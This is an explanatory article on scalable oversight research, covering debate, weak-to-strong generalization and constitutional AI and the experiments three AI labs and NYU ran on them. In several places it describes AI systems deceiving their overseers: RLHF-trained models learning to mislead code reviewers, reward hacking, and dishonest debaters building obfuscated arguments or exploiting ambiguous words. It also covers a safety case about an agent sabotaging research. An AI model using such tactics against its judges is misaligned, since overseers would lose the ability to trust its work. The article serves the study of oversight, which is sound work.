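# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have studied one another's methods for supervising AI

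## Three supervision methods and the labs identified with them

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided. Three of its best-known methods are each usually associated with one company: debate with Google DeepMind, weak-to-strong generalization with OpenAI, and constitutional AI with Anthropic. All three companies have a practical stake in the subject because they train large language models partly on judgments of the models' outputs.

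### Training on a judge's verdict

A language model first learns to predict text. It does not yet reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on some signal of which answers are good. A computer can supply that signal for an arithmetic problem. For most other requests it has usually come from people, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare or score the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. One reason for this approach, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's long statement of its safety plans, is that people find it easier and cheaper to rate an answer than to write one. Because rating still takes time, developers usually train a second model to imitate the raters and supply the rewards in their place.

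A competent programmer can usually review thirty lines of code correctly in ten minutes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether such a program does what the user intended or is safe to run. But the reviewer still has to approve or reject it, and training will then reinforce whatever led to an approval.

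*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which students with programming experience judged a model's programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run the code. After RLHF, the students approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though correctness barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of incorrect programs the students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The model was small, and the students' verdicts were not used to train it. Its reward came from an automatic imitation of a hurried reviewer, based on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The model learned to mislead reviewers from an ordinary training set-up with a slightly careless reward, without being instructed to do so.

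Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the judge instead of doing the task better. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed it among five practical research problems, along with "scalable supervision", which concerned goals that take too many resources to evaluate often. In the 2016 version, a reviewer with enough time could have read the code. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills, where extra time may not help. Judges can also mark down good work. Google DeepMind (2025) recalls in a public post that even Go experts did not realize how good Move 37 was when its program AlphaGo first played it.

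One response is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the judgments that people supply in RLHF and the rest of the training can stay much the same. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that the two performed comparably on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue. An obvious attraction of RLAIF is that it costs less. In a Google DeepMind post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), far too much for a person to judge quickly. They expect developers to use current models to reward the next generation, with people writing the rules, auditing the results and revising the procedure.

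*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, points out that bias or overconfidence in an AI judge can distort training just as a human rater's failings can. A lab that uses its last model to judge its next one also has a weaker system supervising a stronger one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) identify this as the situation in which reward hacking gets worse in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the research paper behind the post.

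### What each method asks of the judge

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, whose verdict can serve as the training reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a human judge; later experiments often use a model. The debaters train by playing against copies of themselves. In the running example, one debater maintains that the program is safe, the other points to a function that deletes the user's files, and the reviewer reads that function instead of a million lines. The method depends on what Irving and his co-authors call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater can win with a false case if the opponent cannot find its flaw or the judge cannot recognize the flaw once shown it.

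In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on a weaker supervisor's labels, with no attempt to improve the supervisor's judgment, in the hope that the model will perform better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues expect this because a model that can write complicated code should already have a fair idea of whether that code follows the user's instructions, so the labels only have to draw out that knowledge. The method therefore requires that the model already has the knowledge, and that training teaches it to judge what the supervisor was trying to judge instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper who was then at OpenAI, discussed the second requirement in a companion post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He wrote that using the method on tasks nobody can check means taking a "leap of faith on generalization",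 and that he was not a fan of doing so.

Constitutional AI is a form of RLAIF in which the judging model works from written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant this way, using roughly ten principles in place of human labels for harmful answers. People still labelled which answers were helpful. To apply the method to programs, the reviewer would write down what makes a program good and have a model read the code. Bai and his colleagues state that the supervising model's ability has to keep pace with that of the model it supervises, and that the supervisor has to stay aligned with its designers' intentions. Both requirements seem modest for short, harmless conversations and much more demanding for a million lines of code.

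These methods can be combined. In his post, Leike suggests, for example, that people could judge a set of debates and a strong model could then generalize from their verdicts to new debates. But debate is meant to improve the judgments used in training, whereas weak-to-strong generalization accepts flawed judgments and relies on the model to generalize well from them. Burns and his colleagues use "scalable oversight" only for work that improves the judgments, and contrast their own work with it, though in its wider sense the term covers all three methods.

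### How good the labels are

The evidence for pairing each method with a lab is uneven. Google DeepMind has stated its preference. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its researchers plan to focus "most heavily on debate". They rank debate above weak-to-strong generalization because they are more hopeful about improving the signal that a judge gives than about understanding and controlling how a model generalizes from a bad one. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of the work of the company's amplified oversight team still goes into experiments on debate. "Amplified oversight" is Google DeepMind's own term. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) use it to mean good supervision of any single case, which need not include coping with a large number of cases.

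The evidence for OpenAI is older and of a different kind. Burns and his colleagues coined the phrase "weak-to-strong generalization" and presented the work as a joint project of the company's Superalignment Generalization team. Leike's post, which followed the paper, explained how the method fitted into OpenAI's alignment plans. The paper and the post show where the method came from and that people at OpenAI took it seriously at the end of 2023, but they don't show what the company favours three years later. Even at the time, Leike expected to use it alongside scalable oversight.

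Anthropic's link to constitutional AI also begins with authorship, since Bai and his colleagues worked there and named the method. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* describes the company's research priorities more broadly. It lists "scaling supervision" among the directions the company is most excited about, along with work on models' inner mechanisms, on rewarding the process a model uses to reach an answer, and on how models learn and generalize. Bai and his colleagues classify constitutional AI as scaling supervision, but other methods could fit that category equally well.

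If authorship decided which lab a method belonged to, debate would belong to OpenAI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, and the company announced the proposal on 3 May 2018 on a web page titled *AI safety via debate*, along with an interface on which people could try the game. A lab's flagship method is therefore best understood as the oversight method most closely identified with it, whether or not the lab invented it. It may be the lab's largest line of work on oversight or only its most famous.

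### Weaker judges as stand-ins

These methods are hard to test because they are meant for cases in which nobody can check the answer, and therefore nobody can check whether the method worked. Researchers simulate such cases by choosing tasks with known answers, assigning the supervision to a person or model that does not know them, and using the answers only for scoring.

Bowman and colleagues set out one version, "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. In the case of programs, non-programmers would try to get reliable code out of a model that codes better than they do, without a programmer's help, and experts would look at the results only at the end. An existing answer key can replace the experts, which makes the experiment much cheaper.

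Later studies often replaced the non-experts as well, with weaker models. Burns and his colleagues trained a large model on a small model's labels and compared it with the same large model trained on the true labels. For debate, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had weaker language models judge stronger ones. On some tasks the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see (information asymmetry). On others the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was a weaker reasoner (capability asymmetry). In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate on mathematics problems, because an answer checker could measure reward hacking exactly while the judge that supplied the rewards never saw the answer key.

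Neither kind of gap closely resembles the future one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that hiding an article leaves the judge's reasoning intact. Future systems, however, will probably also reason and persuade better than their judges. Using a weak model as the judge reproduces some of that difference, but the model may follow arguments so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. Burns and his colleagues raise a different concern about their own design. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, including human errors, and so might imitate a human supervisor more easily than today's large models imitate a small one. Their large models had also been trained on a great deal of competent human work before the experiment, which may have made the right answers easier to draw out.

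The answer key can also help the researchers. Burns and his colleagues disclose that they checked results against the true labels many times while refining their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. A supervisor who cannot check the work gets no such feedback, so Bowman and his colleagues want techniques that succeed on the first attempt. Success on questions with known answers also may not carry over to open-ended work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether debate and related proposals work on research tasks that are hard to supervise.

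### What would make it a portfolio

Researchers at each of the three companies have worked on methods identified with one of the others. Each lab can be described as holding a portfolio, meaning that it deliberately spreads its research effort over several methods and can shift that effort as evidence comes in. The labs sometimes describe themselves in similar terms. Anthropic wants its safety research to cover a wide range of scenarios, and Shah and colleagues write of "big bets" and of broadening their portfolio through collaborations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, made such a shift, according to Shah and Farquhar. It had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into readable parts, but moved most of its effort elsewhere after mainly negative results.

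A list of papers cannot establish that a lab has a portfolio of oversight methods. Some papers may come from projects that researchers brought from previous employers, or from students who published with a mentor at the lab. A team may also train a model on AI feedback only as a baseline for evaluating debate.

For the description to be right, the lab's own staff should do a substantial part of the work. Google DeepMind's safety team advises a great deal of outside research, and a paper from that research may reflect a mentor's interests more than the company's plan. The work also needs models and computing power large enough for a result to change what the lab does next. Finally, the lab should have said somewhere what it wants from each method, ideally before the results were in, because a spread of projects can be accidental.

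The remaining condition is that the lab has used the method in training. This could mean training any model, even in an experiment, or only a model that the lab deploys. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Its example of progress in the field is the 2024 study of debate by Kenton and colleagues, so the statement applies more clearly to debate than to constitutional AI, which began as a method for training an assistant.

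## OpenAI's proposal of debate and the later answers to its main flaw

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in May 2018 as a way of training systems that did not yet exist. Because the conversational models of the time were far from human performance, most of the paper analyses debate in theory, and its one experiment uses pictures instead of language.

### The rules, and why a lie should lose

Both debaters see the same question and state an answer each. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a person reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge might be told to favour whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let a false statement pass.

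Training by self-play had already produced programs that mastered Go. As in RLHF, a second model could replace the human judge in most games. After training, the debater could answer questions without any debate. The debaters also choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In their experiments, Irving and colleagues instead made one debater lie, partly because people given the choice might prefer to be honest, and then the experiments would not show whether lying helps a debater win.

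Lying should lose because a liar has to keep defending the lie. In the game on OpenAI's website, two people argue about a photograph that the judge cannot see. Suppose it shows a cat and one player says it shows a dog. The honest player draws a small rectangle and says the cat's green eye is at the centre of it. The liar cannot admit this and calls the green spot a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit the rest of the picture, and the dispute eventually narrows to one pixel, which the honest player may reveal. Irving and colleagues played the game informally at OpenAI and found that the honest player tended to win, even though they usually slowed the judge's questions to give the liar time to think.

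Under OpenAI's rule, a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, which keeps the debate on a single line of argument. In competitive debating between people, a team loses credit for arguments it leaves unanswered, which encourages both sides to address every argument.

### A debate as a path through a tree

The possible arguments and counterarguments about a question form a tree that is usually far too large to read. A debate follows one path through it. If one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali, the first can object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second can answer that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to check a fact about passports instead of comparing every destination.

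Irving and colleagues describe how debate narrows a dispute, and *Writeup*, a 2020 account of OpenAI's later trials by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, illustrates the method by counting primes. There are eight primes up to 20. A dishonest debater who claims there are nine must state how many lie in each part of the range, and the honest debater chooses which part to dispute.

| Range in dispute | False count | True count | How the dishonest debater divides the false count |
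|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9 | 8 | 5 up to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 up to 5, and 2 from 6 to 10 |
| 6 to 10 | 2 | 1 | No further division: the judge checks five numbers |

If the total is false, the count for at least one part must also be false. The honest debater follows the error into smaller ranges until the judge has only five numbers to check and finds that 7 is the only prime among them. Nobody checks the range from 11 to 20, where the dishonest debater's count was correct. This method saves more work on larger problems. For the primes up to a billion, about thirty halvings would lead to a single number. But the honest debater must know the true count for each part to tell which one to challenge.

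### From NP to PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues use it to estimate how far debate could expand the range of questions a judge can decide. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions such a program can answer alone form the class P.

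A single model can extend this by supplying an answer for the program to check. A filled-in sudoku, for example, is easy to check even for someone who could not have solved it. Problems of this kind form the class NP, which is the limit of what direct judging can handle. For these problems, the judge asks whether some statement x makes H(q, x) true for the question q.

With an opponent, the judge can decide whether there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every reply y. Each further exchange adds another statement and reply to this condition. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. One problem in PSPACE is deciding which side wins from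 a given position in Go when the number of turns is limited. No one could read through all the continuations, but two perfect players can settle the matter by playing one game, and a novice can count the score at the end.

The theorem assumes that the judge applies its rule without error and that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They worry that people might reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe, or might have to approve inferences full of terms they do not understand. Training might also cycle, because both debaters could become honest, forget how to expose a lie for lack of practice, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

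Another difficulty arises when each step of a process is partly random. A dishonest debater can then choose outcomes that are each plausible but together give an absurd result, so the opponent has no obvious step to challenge.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Its judge was a neural network trained to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% of the time with four. In the debate, two players saw the whole image. One committed to the correct digit and the other to a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

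The honest player won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four. Irving and colleagues tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. When the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance and could win with any wrong digit the judge chose, the honest player's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s, possibly because players could reveal only the light pixels of the digit and so could not prove that a stroke was missing.

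These results are weak evidence about debates in language. A player could choose a misleading pixel but could not misreport its value, whereas a debater using language can make false statements. The players were also not trained. A search program chose each move by testing ten thousand continuations against the judge itself. The judge could not see most of the picture, which is an extreme case of information asymmetry, and it never had to follow an argument. Because the comparison was with random pixels, the figures do not show how much the judge gained from having two opposing players instead of one that chose all the evidence.

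### OpenAI's trials with human debaters

No model could yet argue well enough, so OpenAI tested the verbal game on people. Barnes and colleagues describe the experiments, which OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team ran in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued for different answers, one of them wrong, before a judge who did not understand it. In one puzzle, the judge had to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. It set the bar this high because it wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a small statistical one.

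Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of the case. The team therefore split the debate into rounds. Each debater made a few claims, the other objected, and the next round dealt with a single disputed objection. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

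Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous words. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. The debater could defend the increase only if "the iceberg" meant the ice alone, but the spill followed only if it also included the air. The honest debater struggled to explain this change of meaning within the limit of 250 characters per argument.

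The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate has continued since. The liar must then settle on one meaning or contradict itself. Human debaters cannot be copied, so the team designed substitutes, such as questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Cross-examination also strengthens the theoretical result, extending it from PSPACE to a larger class called NEXP.

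### Arguments whose error nobody can find

Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a problem they had no solution for. A dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains a few fatal errors without knowing where they are. The honest debater can be sure the conclusion is false but unable to point to a faulty step. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of more than six hundred digits made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says it has none, arguing that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. X is chosen so that a factor seems about equally likely on either side. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which, round after round, could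 factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do that. So the honest debater guesses which claim is false, the dishonest one divides that range again, and the judge eventually checks a narrow range that almost certainly contains no factor.

The same halving exposed the lie in the prime-counting debate, but there the honest debater knew the true count in each part. The 2018 theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and therefore always have such knowledge.

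A judge who dismissed every argument that is too long to check could also dismiss honest ones. The proof that the quick test works has many steps, and the dishonest debater can insist that one of them must be wrong without saying which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, since the honest side could probably persuade a judge that its proof is much easier to check than a search for factors. Their physics puzzles worried them more, because the honest arguments there ran to about thirty claims with less than half of the argument tree filled in, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

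They also describe how to construct such an argument. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim is true and implies the answer, and repeats the process for each new claim. As far as they could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying. The evidence is limited because they built these arguments themselves and had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Still, the tactic had come up in real debates between people who were trying to win.

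Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited power, debate can establish only what they could themselves verify step by step. In terms of complexity theory, this reduces the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may toss coins. Debate still has some value under this limit, because a model may be able to check far more steps than a person can. But much of what an expert knows comes from experience with many cases and has no short proof that a layperson could follow. Debate would struggle to draw out that kind of knowledge.

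### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed the problem from Google DeepMind, where Irving then worked. In its basic protocol, one debater writes out the complete argument, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can find an error by working through the text. The dishonest claim about RSA-2048 fails under this rule because the debater making it would have to write out a check of every range of possible factors, and there are far too many.

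The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. If a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. For a long legal contract, a person would judge a small, fixed number of sentences.

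Another theorem covers judgments on which people differ. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. The model must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75%. If the opponent disputes the figure, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if about three-quarters of them see the flaw. Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the theorem assumes a limit on how far they can shift the final answer. If slightly changing the probability of each judgment can change the outcome's probability by up to K times as much, the number of human judgments needed grows with K squared. The method therefore saves work only when K is small compared with the length of the argument.

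The main requirement is that the model can write an argument that a person with enough time could check from beginning to end. This keeps the method within the limit that Barnes and Christiano had described, where debaters escape obfuscation if they can write out their whole case, but larger arguments remain out of reach. The new result lets people supervise arguments within that limit with little effort. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list weaker versions of this assumption among their open problems.

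### Asking for probabilities instead of the error

A model that wrote a million-line program would have to document every part so fully that the documentation already answered any plausible objection. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this "a significant sacrifice". The researchers wanted a debate to still follow only a short path through a large tree of arguments, without requiring the honest side to find an error that nobody can find. The team included researchers at Google DeepMind, academics in the United States, and Irving, who had moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

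In their protocol, one debater, the prover, divides its case into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and bets on whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimates. The prover gains only if it can tell in which direction the estimator is wrong.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random, bets that 90% is too low and has the judge settle it, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. The prover therefore no longer benefits from an argument whose error neither side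 can find. In the program example, the estimator can give code a low probability of being correct without locating its bugs, and the prover has to supply good enough tests to raise that probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of the prover, there is an estimator that ensures the prover gains almost nothing by lying, without needing far more computing power than the prover. But their bound on the estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, and at ten subclaims this factor alone exceeds a billion. A trained estimator might need much less, but the guarantee is useful only when each round has few subclaims. The proof also constructs the estimator using a procedure that needs the true answers, so training would have to find a good estimator by other means.

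An honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim it makes and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A number, ρ, measures this stability. If each subclaim has at most a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most ρ times that chance. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most of them did has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are, because at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the claim to be false.

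Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With d rounds, a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ to the power d debates. At five rounds, that is about a thousand debates for the drug studies and a hundred thousand for the ten-step chain.

If a prover can find only unstable arguments, it loses even when it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe kind of error because the estimator can still defeat false arguments. However, it makes the protocol better suited to conclusions with many independent lines of support than to mathematical proofs, which a single wrong step can invalidate. The researchers suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and debate the rest. It is still unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. The theorem also does not guarantee the right verdict in each debate, because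 it shows only that correct answers score higher on average.

The main theorem of the original preprint contained an error caused by the definition of stability. Three of the authors found and fixed it, and the July 2026 version uses a corrected definition.

A similar condition appears in work without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which they say may be unrealistic. They instead have a single model prove to the judge that it has carried out a computation correctly. Older proofs of this kind fail when the computation consults something that nobody can write out as a formula, such as human judgment. One of their solutions covers computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, so the judge can rely on spot checks. Barnes and Christiano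 had also expected debate to remain trustworthy for arguments "robust enough" to survive a few flaws. Three quite different approaches thus work best on conclusions that do not depend on a single step, so the restriction is less likely to be a quirk of one protocol.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

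Their case depends on four claims: the agent has become good at the debate game, being good at it implies being mostly honest, the agent does not become much less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, but only under their own assumptions about arguments and judges. Experiments have to test whether training produces a strong debater. The tolerance for errors depends on the job. A company can repeat a doubtful experiment, but it may not be able to undo a single act of sabotage.

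Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" and offer it as a guide to the missing research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for tending to justify a system after its developers have built it. Safety-critical industries instead use safety cases throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because it specifies how to train the agent before and during its use.

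## Debate experiments at New York University and Anthropic, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI's trials with physics puzzles were small, and the team picked tricky questions to find the limits of debate, so the trials could not show how much debate helps a judge across a large set of questions. Researchers at New York University (NYU) began to measure this in 2022. The head of their group, Samuel Bowman, also worked at Anthropic, and by 2023 NYU and Anthropic shared an agenda for debate research. Debate did not help in the first two NYU experiments. In the 2023 experiment that did find a benefit, the judge could see less and the debaters could argue for longer.

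### Questions about a long story

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. The question writers read each text in full and tried to write questions that nobody could answer by searching for a phrase. Other people then had 45 seconds to search the text and answer each question. If most of them failed, but readers with unlimited time agreed on the answer, the question counted as hard and its writer earned a bonus. About half the questions met this standard. On a sample of the questions, the majority vote of three new readers was correct 93.5% of the time. The best model of the time scored 55.4%.

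Such questions suit debate because the researchers know the answer, while a person who has not read the story cannot easily find it. In the version that became standard, two debaters read the story and the judge does not. The judge sees the question, two possible answers and the debaters' arguments. Because the stories are fiction, the judge can seldom work out the answer from general knowledge. Debaters may quote short extracts, and the software marks the ones that match the text exactly. This prevents debaters from passing off invented passages as genuine, though they can still mislead by choosing or interpreting passages selectively.

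### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). The writers produced 2,944 short arguments, half of them for wrong answers. They earned ten cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and fifty cents for a wrong one, which is harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who could open the story but had only 90 seconds per question, too little time to read it.

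For the largest group of questions, about half the total, judges who had only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Adding the writers' chosen quotations apparently helped, raising accuracy to 73.3%. Adding the arguments as well apparently did not help, and accuracy was 71.7%.

Parrish and her colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because they were written independently, so neither side pointed out the weaknesses in the other's case. Some judges also disregarded the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they mistrusted and ignored them. The time limit seems a less likely cause, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

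The next experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested the first of these explanations. Ten professional writers added a reply to each existing argument. One question asked what an alien ship's main concern was. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. A writer defending the wrong answer quoted a real line from the story saying the masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and added that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The writer of the reply pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

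The judges this time were the best 16 of 32 candidates. They had five minutes and could decline to answer. They answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% with the first arguments, and 72.2% with the replies. The share they got wrong rose from about 17% to about 21%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments to reward caution, judges declined to answer about a fifth to a quarter of the questions, and the arguments still made no difference.

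The researchers suspected that the questions were the cause. Some asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a writer could make a reasonable case for either answer. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that at least 85% of the replies clearly answered the argument they were meant to rebut.

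### What people achieved with one model

A month after the two-turn paper, Anthropic published a much more encouraging result for a simpler method. To try out sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues let people chat freely with a language model trained with RLHF, with no second model to contradict it. They tested two groups of five hired participants on 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. One group had five minutes for each *QuALITY* question, this time with all four possible answers. The other answered questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions.

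| Who answered | *QuALITY*, five-minute limit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| People with the model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 86.0% | 78.0% |

These figures leave out two participants, one from each group, who had scored 89% and 84% without help. Bowman and his colleagues reasoned that a person who outperforms the model cannot stand in for a supervisor who knows less than the model. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help.

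The *QuALITY* participants found the model most reliable when they asked it for quotations and checked them against the text. Quotations also improved accuracy in the first NYU experiment. Both results suggest that much of the benefit came from directing people to the right part of the story. A judge who can then read that part may have little need for an argument about it.

The conversations also left participants confident in some wrong answers. When the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right on 88% of the *QuALITY* questions and 81% of the exam questions. People sometimes accepted a plausible falsehood because they lacked the knowledge to check it. Bowman and his colleagues called free conversation a trivial baseline and wanted debate to be tested. They thought debate especially suitable for sandwiching because a model assigned the wrong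 answer has to argue misleadingly, even if it is normally helpful, so the judge faces something closer to a deceptive system.

### Consultancy as a bad case of RLHF

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with a format they called consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has an even chance of defending the right or the wrong answer. They wanted to test whether judges do better after a debate than after hearing from one expert. The consultant may write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the maximum amount of text per round is the same in both formats.

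Consultancy resembles RLHF because one person evaluates the output of one system that knows more. Michael and his colleagues describe it as a worst-case variant of RLHF because half of all consultants set out to deceive the judge from the start, whereas a model trained with RLHF may mislead people only occasionally and without planning to. With half the consultants dishonest, a judge would be right only half the time by believing every one of them.

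*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) questions whether the expert should have to argue for an assigned answer. It argues that even an AI system that may be scheming could choose its own side, as long as developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. The single expert would then presumably defend the truth more than half the time, so the comparison would favour debate less.

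### Debates between experienced debaters

The 2023 experiment used people as stand-ins for future AI debaters. Its 19 participants, including 12 members of NYU's student debating team and six of the researchers, took turns debating and judging between February and August. All the questions came from the hard part of *QuALITY*, and the researchers left out any that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation.

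After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was to be right, asked questions if necessary, and decided whether to continue the debate. The final score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1. After two continuations, a judge scored about −0.25 for giving the right answer 90% and about −3.4 for giving it 10%. Judges therefore had a reason to report their real confidence and to stop once another round was unlikely to teach them much.

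| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

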